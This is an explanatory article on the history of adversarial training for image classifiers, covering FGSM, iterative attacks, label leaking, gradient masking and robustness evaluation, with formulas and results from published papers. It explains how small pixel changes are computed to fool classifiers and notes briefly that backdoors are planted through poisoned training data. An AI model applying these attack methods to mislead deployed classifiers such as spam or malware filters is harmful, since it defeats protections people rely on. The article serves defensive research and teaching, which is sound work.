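# How adversarial training moved from FGSM to PGD and the minimax problem to TRADES, and what each step changed

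## What is adversarial training, and what is it meant to prevent?

Adversarial training is a method for making a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, keep its answer when someone makes small, deliberate changes to the input. Throughout training, an algorithm alters training images to increase the current model's error, and the model learns from the altered images with their correct labels. The method developed around image recognition, where such changes can mislead ordinarily trained models. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that changing each pixel by at most 2 steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale reduced a standard network's accuracy on a large collection of test photographs from 78.4% to 30.8%.

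The plainest reason to want a remedy is that spam filters and malware detectors face real attackers. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give other reasons that apply even without attackers. A system that fails once in a billion cases will almost certainly pass a million random tests (the chance of catching the fault is just under 0.1%), but a search for the worst case may find the fault. They also note that a model can beat humans on ordinary images yet do no better than random guessing once an adversary has altered them, so it probably doesn't tell a cat from a dog the way people do.

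Adversarial training addresses only changes that someone makes to an input after training has ended. An attacker can also tamper with the training data, for instance to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that later produces a chosen wrong answer. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 treatment of deep learning theory, separates the two problems and notes that adversarial training may make a classifier more robust to small changes in each image without revealing a backdoor.

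### From pixels to a loss

To a model, an image is a list of numbers x, one for each pixel, or three for each pixel if the image is in colour. Here the numbers run from 0 to 1 unless the text gives the 0 to 255 scale. A neural network with weights θ turns x into one score per class, z₁, z₂ and so on, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(i | x) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

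With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The prediction is the class with the highest probability.

Training needs a number for how wrong the model is on an image whose true label is y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class:

L(θ, x, y) = −log p(y | x)

In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is the true one and 2.41 if the third is. Training minimises this loss instead of the number of mistakes because that number stays flat as the weights change a little and then jumps when a prediction flips, which gives an optimiser no direction to follow. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) point out in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that minimising the error rate directly is computationally intractable. Cross-entropy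 is a surrogate loss, a smooth quantity that one minimises in place of the error rate in the hope that the error rate will fall too.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, ∇θL, gives how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Ordinary training improves the model by repeatedly moving the weights a small step against this gradient. The loss also depends on the image. With the weights fixed, the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter, so a small step along it makes the image harder for the model to classify. Backpropagation computes both gradients efficiently, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built their attack on the input gradient.

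One more quantity comes up later. Cross-entropy compares a prediction with a label, but sometimes the comparison is between two predictions, say p for the original image and q for the altered one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does this:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is calculated from the two predictions without using the true label. It is zero when the predictions are identical and positive otherwise. If an alteration moves a two-class prediction from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), the divergence is about 0.23. The order matters, because swapping the two predictions gives about 0.31.

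### Adversarial examples and the budget

The attacker adds a change δ to an image x, producing x′ = x + δ. Each pixel (in a colour image, each of its three colour values) can change by at most ε. This condition is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞, the ℓ∞ norm, is the largest absolute value of any entry in δ. The images within this limit make up the ℓ∞ ball around x, which is a cube because the attacker may change every pixel by the full ε at once. The result must also be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1.

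An adversarial example is an image in this ball that the model misclassifies. Carlini and colleagues mention that some authors also require the model to have classified the original correctly. Descriptions of training often use the term more loosely for any image the attack produces, whether or not the model misclassifies it.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack, and the figure means little without the name of the attack and the budget. It also matters what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack the attacker has the model itself and uses its gradients. In a transfer attack the attacker computes the altered images on some other model and then tries them on the target, which often works. The gap between the two can be wide. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017),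 in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran the same seven-step attack, with a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, against a model with a clean accuracy of 87.3%:

| Source of the gradients | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model itself (white-box) | 50.0% |
| A separate copy with the same adversarial training | 64.2% |
| A copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

The last row alone would make the problem look nearly solved. Carlini and colleagues therefore want defenders to assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence. Cryptographers have followed this rule, known as Kerckhoffs' principle, since the nineteenth century.

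### The discovery of 2013

Attacks on spam filters are older than deep learning, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, recall. What Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 was that deep image classifiers, then the pride of the field, were open to changes too small to see. They did not fix a budget. They looked for the smallest change that would make the model give a chosen wrong label t, and since that problem is very hard to solve as it stands, they solved an easier one. Carlini and Wagner restate it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) as

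minimise c · ‖x′ − x‖₂² + L(θ, x′, t), with every value of x′ between 0 and 1

Here ‖x′ − x‖₂ is the straight-line distance between the two images. The first term keeps the new image close to the old one, and the second pulls the prediction towards t. The constant c sets the balance between them. If c is too large, the image barely changes and the model still classifies it correctly, while a c that is too small changes the image more than necessary. An outer search therefore tries different values of c. For each value, the optimiser L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno) works towards a minimum, using past gradients to estimate how the loss curves.

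The search reliably found altered images that fooled the network. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, some of these images were so close to the originals that people could not tell them apart. An image made to fool one network also often fooled others with a different architecture or different training data. This is evidence against the idea that the errors are accidents particular to each network.

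Szegedy and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, who included Szegedy, this regularised the network somewhat (it reduced overfitting to the training set), but nobody showed that it improved on dropout, a standard way of reducing overfitting, on a leading benchmark. They attributed this partly to the amount of computation required. Suppose that one search tries ten values of c and computes twenty gradients for each. A single altered image then takes 200 gradient computations, where ordinary training needs one per image. The search also has to be repeated throughout training, because every update of the weights changes the model that the images were made to fool. This made large-scale experiments impractical, so adversarial training needed an attack that took less computation.

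### Three datasets and their budgets

Nearly all the experiments in this history use one of three collections of images.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Usual ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels, greyscale | 10 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs of animals and vehicles, 32 × 32 pixels, colour | 10 | 8/255, about 0.031 |
| ImageNet | larger photographs, colour | 1,000 | 4/255, about 0.016 |

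The MNIST budget is much larger than the others, but MNIST images are almost pure black and white. Each pixel means "ink" or "no ink", and Goodfellow and colleagues observed that people can still read the digits easily after changes of about this size. An attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. Mądry and colleagues make this point about an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7.

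For the two sets of photographs, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, adopted the budgets in the table for a public leaderboard of robust models, on the ground that the true label should stay the same everywhere in the ball. The choice has lasted. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) uses 8/255 as the most common CIFAR setting, and the ImageNet models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) had their training and their tests at 4/255. (Papers write the CIFAR-10 budget as 8, 8/255 or 0.031. These are the same thing, give or take a rounding error.)

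A ball of this kind only roughly approximates the changes people cannot see. Rotating a photograph slightly changes many pixels by far more than 8/255 without bothering a viewer. Carlini and colleagues concede that the setting is highly limited, but they defend it because a model that fails in it will almost certainly also fail against more realistic attackers, and because the definition is exact enough for an experiment to refute a claim of robustness.

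### Why an attack gives only an upper limit

True robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no image in the ball fools the model. Nobody can measure it by trying every image in the ball, because there are too many. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a budget of 8 lets most of them take 17 different whole-number settings, so the number of possible images has about 3,780 digits. More efficient exact methods do not scale to large networks. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, so no known method solves it efficiently in general.

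So researchers run an attack. If it finds an altered image that the model misclassifies, the model is not robust on that test image. If it finds none, there may be none, or the attack may have missed it. Accuracy under any one attack is therefore at or above the true figure, and stronger attacks bring it down. With a budget of 0.3, the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues scored 95.6% against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step, and 93.2% against 40 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small ones. It scored 89.3% against PGD with 100 steps and 20 random starting points. Even a long PGD search can miss many misclassified images. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), a different type of attack gave an adversarially trained MNIST model a robust accuracy more than 22 percentage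 points lower than PGD had.

An attack can also fail because of rounding. Each term in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input is multiplied by either the probability of a wrong class or one minus the probability of the true class. When a model is so certain of the true class that a computer rounds these factors to zero, the attack has no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem. They divided all its scores by a constant, which doesn't change its predictions, and PGD then found adversarial examples it had missed. This is an example of gradient masking, in which a model appears robust because its gradients mislead the attack.

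Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a remedy. It is a fixed set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 published models. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10 percentage points. AutoAttack has been the common test since, but its figures are also only upper limits on robust accuracy. Certification methods give a lower limit by proving that no adversarial example exists for some share of the images, but that share is often far too low, especially for models trained without certification.

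Preparing a model for the worst image in the ball also requires finding that image, and an attack is the only practical way to search for it. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the ordinary loss on clean images with the loss on images altered by FGSM. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues dropped the clean images and trained only on images produced by PGD. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, restores the ordinary loss on clean images and adds a penalty for the largest change in the model's prediction that an attack can produce.

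## How does the fast gradient sign method work, and what did training on it achieve?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, needs only one gradient computation to produce an altered image, while the search that Szegedy and colleagues used a year earlier could take hundreds. FGSM needs only one because it treats the loss as a linear function of the pixels within the perturbation budget, which is an approximation.

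### From the gradient to the attack

Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), with one entry per pixel. For a small change δ,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants the sum on the right to be as large as possible, with every δᵢ between −ε and ε. The limit on one pixel doesn't depend on what happens to the others, so the attacker can deal with each term separately. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is δᵢ = ε, and where it is negative the best choice is −ε. Either way the term contributes ε|gᵢ|. Putting the pixels together gives the attack:

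x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, derives the same result from the general fact that, within an ℓ∞ ball of size ε, a linear function can increase by at most ε times the ℓ1 norm of its weights.

Only the sign of each entry matters. A pixel with a gradient of 0.001 moves as far as a pixel with a gradient of 5, because the budget limits each pixel on its own and leaves no reason to save on the unimportant ones. (Under a limit on the straight-line distance between the two images, the best step would follow the gradient itself.)

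Suppose, for example, that a linear classifier has 784 weights, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit, that each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and that ε is 0.25. The attack shifts the score by 784 × 0.01 × 0.25 = 1.96. If each pixel instead goes up or down by 0.25 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the shift has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √784 × 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.07. Both methods change every pixel by 0.25, but the attack shifts the score 28 times as far as typical noise does. If the original score is 1 and the model converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the attack lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.28, while typical noise changes it by about 0.01.

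The factor of 28 is the square root of the number of pixels, so it grows with the size of the image.

Deep networks are not linear, but the attack worked on them too. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate to 99.9% for a softmax classifier without hidden layers and to 89.4% for a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs. The maxout network assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. They also changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, gave to an ImageNet photograph by altering each pixel value by about the smallest step in an 8-bit image file.

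### Logistic regression, where the attack is exact

For one kind of model the linear approximation involves no error. Logistic regression separates two classes, here with the labels y = 1 and y = −1, by computing a linear score w·x + b and passing it through the logistic function. Its cross-entropy loss is

ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ)

The softplus function ζ(z) is close to zero when z is very negative and close to z when z is large. The margin, y(w·x + b), is positive when the model is right and grows with its confidence in the correct label.

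Softplus always rises with z, so the worst image in the ball is the one with the smallest margin. The margin is linear in the pixels. The worst change is therefore δ = −εy · sign(w), which is exactly what FGSM computes, and it lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁ (leaving aside the rule that pixels must stay between 0 and 1). Training on the worst image means minimising the average of

ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

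Goodfellow and colleagues' printed formula has the label in the wrong place, so it penalises large weights on one class and rewards them on the other. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor pointed this out in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018), and the version above matches their correction.

The new term looks like L1 weight decay, an older method that adds λ‖w‖₁ to the loss to keep the weights small:

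ζ(−y(w·x + b)) + λ‖w‖₁

Adversarial training instead puts the penalty inside the softplus, where it pushes the weights towards zero with a strength of ε times the slope of the softplus. That slope shrinks as the margin grows, whereas a penalty outside the softplus has the same strength λ throughout training. With ε‖w‖₁ = 1.96, as in the worked example, the slope is 0.72 for an image with a margin of 1 and 0.006 for an image with a margin of 7, so the penalty almost disappears for images the model classifies correctly by a wide margin.

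Goodfellow and colleagues considered this an important advantage. They added that weight decay overestimates the danger when there are many classes, because a single change to the image usually can't push every class's score in its worst direction at once. In their MNIST experiments, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25. L1 weight decay on the first layer, with a coefficient of just 0.0025, left the network stuck at over 5% error on the training set, and smaller coefficients brought no benefit.

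Galloway and colleagues doubt that the penalty disappears in practice. They returned to a test from the 2014 paper, in which logistic regression told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error on clean images and 99% error under FGSM at a budget of 0.25. When they trained on FGSM examples with that budget, the model spent most of its training on the steep part of the softplus, where the penalty acts as if it were outside the softplus. The weights kept shrinking and the training loss rose. The final model reached about 96% accuracy on clean images and 71% under FGSM, but changing about 20 well-chosen pixels by a large amount reduced its accuracy to chance. Very strong L1 weight decay also cut the FGSM error, to 25%, so on this small problem the older method came closer to matching FGSM training than the single comparison in 2014 suggested.

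Adversarial training resembles an L1 penalty even more closely in linear regression, which predicts a number rather than a class. The worst squared error in the ball is (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖₁)². *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) reports that minimising this error sets many weights to exactly zero, and that the weights change with ε almost as they do with λ in the Lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty.

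### Training on a mixture

A deep network has no such closed formula, so the attack has to run during training. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised

α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

with α = 0.5, which gives the clean image and its FGSM version equal weight. They picked 0.5 as a first guess and, since it worked, tried nothing else. Each training step computes the loss on a batch of clean images, uses the input gradient to make the altered batch, computes the loss there with the same labels, and updates the weights on the average of the two. One backward pass on the clean batch yields the gradients for both the pixels and the weights, so the whole procedure takes roughly twice the computation of ordinary training. The altered images always match the current weights, which was the expensive part of the 2013 method.

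The derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so the weight update treats the altered images as fixed and doesn't account for how the attack will change with the new weights. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried attacks without this limitation, such as adding the scaled gradient itself, but found that they regularised the network much less, and suspected that these examples were too easy.

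### The MNIST results of 2014

The result in the 2014 paper's abstract is for clean images. Adversarial training reduced the test error of a maxout network with dropout from 0.94% to 0.84%, a difference of ten images out of the 10,000 in the MNIST test set.

Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14%. With adversarial training, the error on clean validation images became too flat to show when to stop, so they used the error on adversarial validation images instead. Four of the five runs had an error of 0.77% and one had 0.83%, for an average of 0.782%. This was the best published result for models that ignore how the pixels are arranged, but its difference from the previous best of 0.79% is well within chance. The drop from 1.14% is much stronger evidence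 that adversarial training reduced overfitting.

The network also became more robust:

| Training of the maxout network | Error on FGSM examples, ε = 0.25 | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random change of +ε or −ε in each pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Random change between −ε and ε in each pixel | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Clean and FGSM images | 17.9% | 81.4% |

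The two rows with random noise are controls, and they show that random disturbances of the same size don't work as well. This is because noise hardly changes the score, as in the worked example, so training on noise rarely includes images that are hard for the model. Goodfellow and colleagues compare adversarial training to searching through the noisy versions of an image for the ones that the model gets wrong.

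The 17.9% error rate may make the network look more robust than it was, because it was measured with the same attack and budget that had produced the training images. Examples made on the ordinary network fooled the new one slightly more often, in 19.6% of cases, although a white-box attack should beat a transfer attack. Researchers later came to treat this pattern as a warning sign of gradient masking. FGSM can also overstate the robustness of a network with no defence. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) reports that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network attacked with a budget of 4/255 had an accuracy of 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD.

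This does little to undermine the paper, whose aim was a better regulariser. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that the model had become "somewhat resistant". They also noted that the procedure could be seen as minimising the worst-case error under attack, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made the training objective in 2017.

### Are networks too linear?

FGSM came out of Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that the near-linearity of neural networks is enough to explain adversarial examples. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train, and many tiny changes to the inputs of a linear function can add up to a large change in its output. Szegedy and colleagues had instead blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. They thought adversarial examples lay in tiny pockets that are everywhere in the space of images but that a random image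 almost never hits, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" supports its linear explanation with more than the success of the attack. When an MNIST image was moved steadily along the FGSM direction, the class scores changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of step sizes. If adversarial examples lay in small pockets, the wrong answer would have come and gone. Linearity could also explain why adversarial examples transfer, because if different networks all resemble the same linear classifier, the same direction should fool them all. When a maxout network and a plain softmax classifier both misclassified an adversarial image, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which responds only near particular points and is far from linear, agreed with the maxout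 network in 54.3% of such cases. It also made many mistakes under FGSM (55.4%), but its average confidence in them was only 1.2%.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected to the argument from dimension. Adding pixels increases the attacker's shift w·δ, but it also increases the score w·x that the shift has to overcome. If both grow in proportion, larger images are no easier to attack. To test this, they enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. Fooling either classifier on 99% of the digits required a root-mean-square pixel change of about 0.16. They also built a linear classification problem with no adversarial examples. In each image, the left half is noise and the right half is all black or all white. The classifier learns to use the right half, and an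 attacker can reach its decision boundary only by turning that half grey, which a person would notice.

This refutes the claim that linearity and high dimension are enough. Dimension can still matter, because the objection depends on the weights lining up with the image. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, the contributions to w·x largely cancel, and the score grows only with the square root of the number of pixels, while the attacker's shift grows with the number itself. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, proved a similar result for networks with random weights. As the dimension grows, a single gradient step that is vanishingly small relative to the image flips the output with a probability approaching 1, however wide the network is. Trained networks lie somewhere between having weights that line up with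 the image and having random ones.

Experiments on real photographs support the view that dimension matters. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution images to several smaller sizes and attacked many architectures at each size. The attack needed less distortion at higher resolutions, even against networks with robustness enhancements. The enlarged digits of 2016 may have behaved differently because interpolation adds pixels without adding detail, or because the classifier was linear. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes from geometry and the data or from network architecture.

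A second criticism is that networks may not be linear over the distance an attack covers. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed a way to find every point on a line between two images where a network passes from one linear piece to another. The path from an image to its FGSM version crossed many pieces, typically more than a path of the same length in a random direction, and the gradient along it differed from its starting value by more than 250% on average. Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that the linear explanation is false. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because FGSM needs only the slope along the path, and a gradient can change a great deal at right angles to the path without changing that slope. The proof by Montanari and Wu also requires near-linearity only along the path. Still, a drop from 38.0% to 0.2% when the attack takes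 20 steps is hard to reconcile with a loss that is close to linear throughout the ball.

Robust networks are more linear than ordinary ones, which is the finding that fits the phrase "too linear" least well. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues continued training their CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples, the curvature of its loss with respect to the pixels fell sharply. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD rose to 56.9%, close to the 61.0% under FGSM, so the one-step attack was now nearly as effective as the 20-step one. To test whether the low curvature caused the robustness or was a side effect, they trained networks with a penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples. At a budget of 8/255, one such network reached 36.3% accuracy under PGD, against 43.7% with adversarial training and 0.0% with ordinary training.

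FGSM treats the loss as linear in the input. If the loss actually curves upwards, it rises faster than the gradient predicts, and a smaller change is enough to fool the model. If it is linear, changing each pixel by up to ε raises the loss by at most ε‖g‖₁, where g is the gradient, and this is harmless as long as the gradient is small. The linear classifiers of 2014 were fragile because they had a steep slope in many pixels at once. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) found something compatible with this in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*. They trained small MNIST networks with different amounts of weight decay, as a rough way of varying the size of the linear coefficients. Smaller coefficients clearly changed how confident the networks were under FGSM, but had no consistent effect on how often they were wrong.

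No other explanation has replaced it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* attributes the problem to the size of the region that a network confidently assigns to each class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this region extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while the natural images of a class vary in around 20, so every image lies close to the region of every class. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suspect that adversarial examples arise because networks pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions, which makes the features interfere with one another. They too see no consensus on the mechanism.

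Adversarial training with a single attack step relies on the loss staying close enough to linear for that step to find a nearly worst-case image, but training itself can change how linear the loss is. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) measured how far the loss departs from its linear approximation on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The departure was roughly a hundred times as large after training with one or two attack steps as after training with four or more.

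## Why did models trained on single-step attacks only look robust?

In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues extended single-step adversarial training from handwritten digits to ImageNet. When a one-step attack could change each pixel by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, their network classified 74.5% of photographs correctly, almost as many as without an attack. When the attack took about ten smaller steps within the same limit, accuracy was 3.0%. Researchers concluded in 2017 that training had changed the network's gradients so that a single step no longer reached the images it misclassified, although such images still existed within the limit.

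### The ImageNet experiment

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, a leading image classifier of the time, on 50 machines that each handled 32 photographs at once. In every batch of 32 they replaced 16 photographs with altered versions, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had used each clean image together with its altered version. The loss was

(Σ L over clean images + 0.3 · Σ L over altered images) / (16 + 0.3 · 16)

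which gives the altered photographs about 23% of the total weight. Each batch had to contain both kinds, because the network used batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the values inside a network by their mean and spread over the batch. Altering all 32 photographs cost another 1.3 percentage points of clean accuracy and brought no clear gain in robustness.

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" found that a network trained with a fixed perturbation size ε became robust only to perturbations of that size. It therefore drew a new ε for each adversarial image, between 0 and 16, with small values more likely than large ones.

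The attack was a variant of FGSM that pulls the image towards a wrong class:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL))

Here y_LL is the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability for the image. The minus sign makes the loss for that class fall, so its probability rises. The iterative version repeats this in steps of one brightness level, computing a new gradient each time and clipping the result back into the ball. It takes 10 steps at a budget of 8 and 20 steps at a budget of 16.

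| Training | Attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One step | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Adversarial | One step | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Ordinary | Iterative | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial | Iterative | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

(The clean figures differ slightly because the two tests used networks from different points in training.)

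Adversarial training raised accuracy by 47 percentage points against the one-step attack at a budget of 8, but by about one point against the iterative attack. Against an iterative version of ordinary FGSM, the adversarially trained network scored 23.5%, lower than the ordinary network's 26.4%.

In the second row of the table, accuracy is higher at a budget of 8 than at a budget of 2. This is a warning sign, because the larger ball contains the smaller one, so its worst image can't be easier to classify. The ordinary network's accuracy also rises slightly at the largest budget, where one long step can overshoot.

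Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative attacks. This took a lot of computation and lowered clean accuracy, and the network did not become robust. They suspected that robustness to so many different changes might need a much larger model, since bigger networks had gained more from adversarial training in their experiments. A year later, Mądry and colleagues found that multi-step training does work, but needs a large network.

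Kurakin and colleagues were at first somewhat reassured that iterative attacks transferred poorly between networks. They took altered images that fooled the network they were made on, with a perturbation budget of 16, and tested them on other networks. Between 47% and 59% of the FGSM images also fooled the second network, compared with 9% to 15% of the images from the iterative least-likely-class attack. An attacker without access to the model would therefore do best with a one-step attack, which the training seemed to stop.

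### Label leaking

The least-likely class was a remedy for a strange result. When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with FGSM itself, the network did better on the attacked photographs than on the clean ones:

| Attack used for training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

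FGSM uses the true label to compute the change it makes to an image, and that change is a simple, predictable function of the image and the label. "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" suggests that the network learns to recognise the pattern and infers the label from it, and calls this label leaking. A label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an image altered by an attack that used the true label, but misclassifies the corresponding image from an attack that did not.

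"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" re-examined the MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues and found that it leaked labels too. The network misclassified 79 of the 10,000 clean test digits but classified them correctly after the attack, at a perturbation budget of 0.3. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused many more errors than label leaking prevented.

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" recommends training with one-step attacks that don't use the true label. Among the training methods it compared, stepping towards the least likely class or a random class gave the best combination of clean and robust accuracy. Using the model's own prediction as the label worked badly. A network trained this way was 40.9% accurate under FGSM at a budget of 8, compared with 37.9% for one with no adversarial training. This is puzzling, since the model's prediction is correct for about three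 in four photographs.

*Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) disputes the advice. In its experiments, FGSM was a stronger attack than either alternative, both against an ordinary network and against networks trained on each of the three attacks. Because training should use a strong attack, the paper returns to FGSM.

Training on an attack that doesn't use the true label doesn't reliably prevent the effect either. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, trained a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network on the least-likely-class attack. Its accuracy was 92.3% on clean images and 95.2% under FGSM with a budget of 16, but 9.2% under an iterative attack with a budget of only 4.

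Na and colleagues measured how well the gradient at the clean image, the only gradient FGSM uses, agrees with the gradient further along the attack's path. In the adversarially trained network, the agreement vanished quickly, and the correlation was slightly negative at distances between about 1 and 3. Going further in the original direction then lowers the loss again, which helps the classifier. This could explain the apparent robustness without assuming a hidden pattern in the attack.

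There is also evidence for the first explanation. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) attacked an FGSM-trained MNIST network with a budget of 1, which replaces the digit with the attack's pattern. The network still gave the right answer 43% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. Both mechanisms may well operate together. Mądry and colleagues describe label leaking more broadly as overfitting, because FGSM produces a very restricted set of altered images and a network can learn that set without learning anything about the rest of the ball.

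### Two ways to make the training loss small

The second explanation concerns the shape of the loss around an image, and Tramèr and colleagues built a general argument on it. Because the altered images depend on the model's own gradient, there are at least two very different ways for the training loss to be as small as possible:

1. The loss is low everywhere in the ball, so there are no adversarial examples.
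2. The model is as vulnerable as an undefended one, but its gradient at the clean image points somewhere harmless.

They call the second a degenerate minimum. It satisfies the training objective perfectly, and it is a case of gradient masking because gradient-based attacks go in the wrong direction.

This can happen even with a one-pixel image. Suppose the budget is 0.3 and the loss at the original value is 0.1. As the pixel gets brighter, the loss rises to 0.2 over the first 0.01, then falls back to 0.1 and stays there. As the pixel gets darker, the loss dips slightly and then climbs to 3. Because the loss at the original value increases with brightness, FGSM adds 0.3 to the pixel and produces an image with a loss of only 0.1. The model seems to handle adversarial examples well, but the image that is 0.3 darker, where the loss is 3, is never used in training.

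Training can produce this outcome without being designed to. The weight update treats the altered images as fixed, so it doesn't optimize the weights to redirect the gradient. But once the gradient produces easy images, the loss on them is close to zero and has little further effect on the weights, and nothing else in the objective corrects the problem.

Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, followed this process on CIFAR-10. They trained a large network on FGSM examples and compared the average loss under FGSM with the average loss under PGD, at a budget of 8. After 4,000 updates the two were similar, so FGSM was still finding nearly the worst images. After 60,000 updates the loss under PGD was far higher. The network's scores for FGSM images and for multi-step images began to diverge after about 8,000 updates. In a network trained on PGD examples,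 no such gap appeared at any stage. Single-step training therefore seems to start out on the right path and leave it later. (Researchers now call the sudden form of this collapse catastrophic overfitting.)

### The evidence from ImageNet

To show that the 2016 network was close to the degenerate minimum, Tramèr and colleagues first compared the single-step attack with a strong iterative attack on the same model. The single step produced 19% of the iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3, and 7% on the adversarially trained one.

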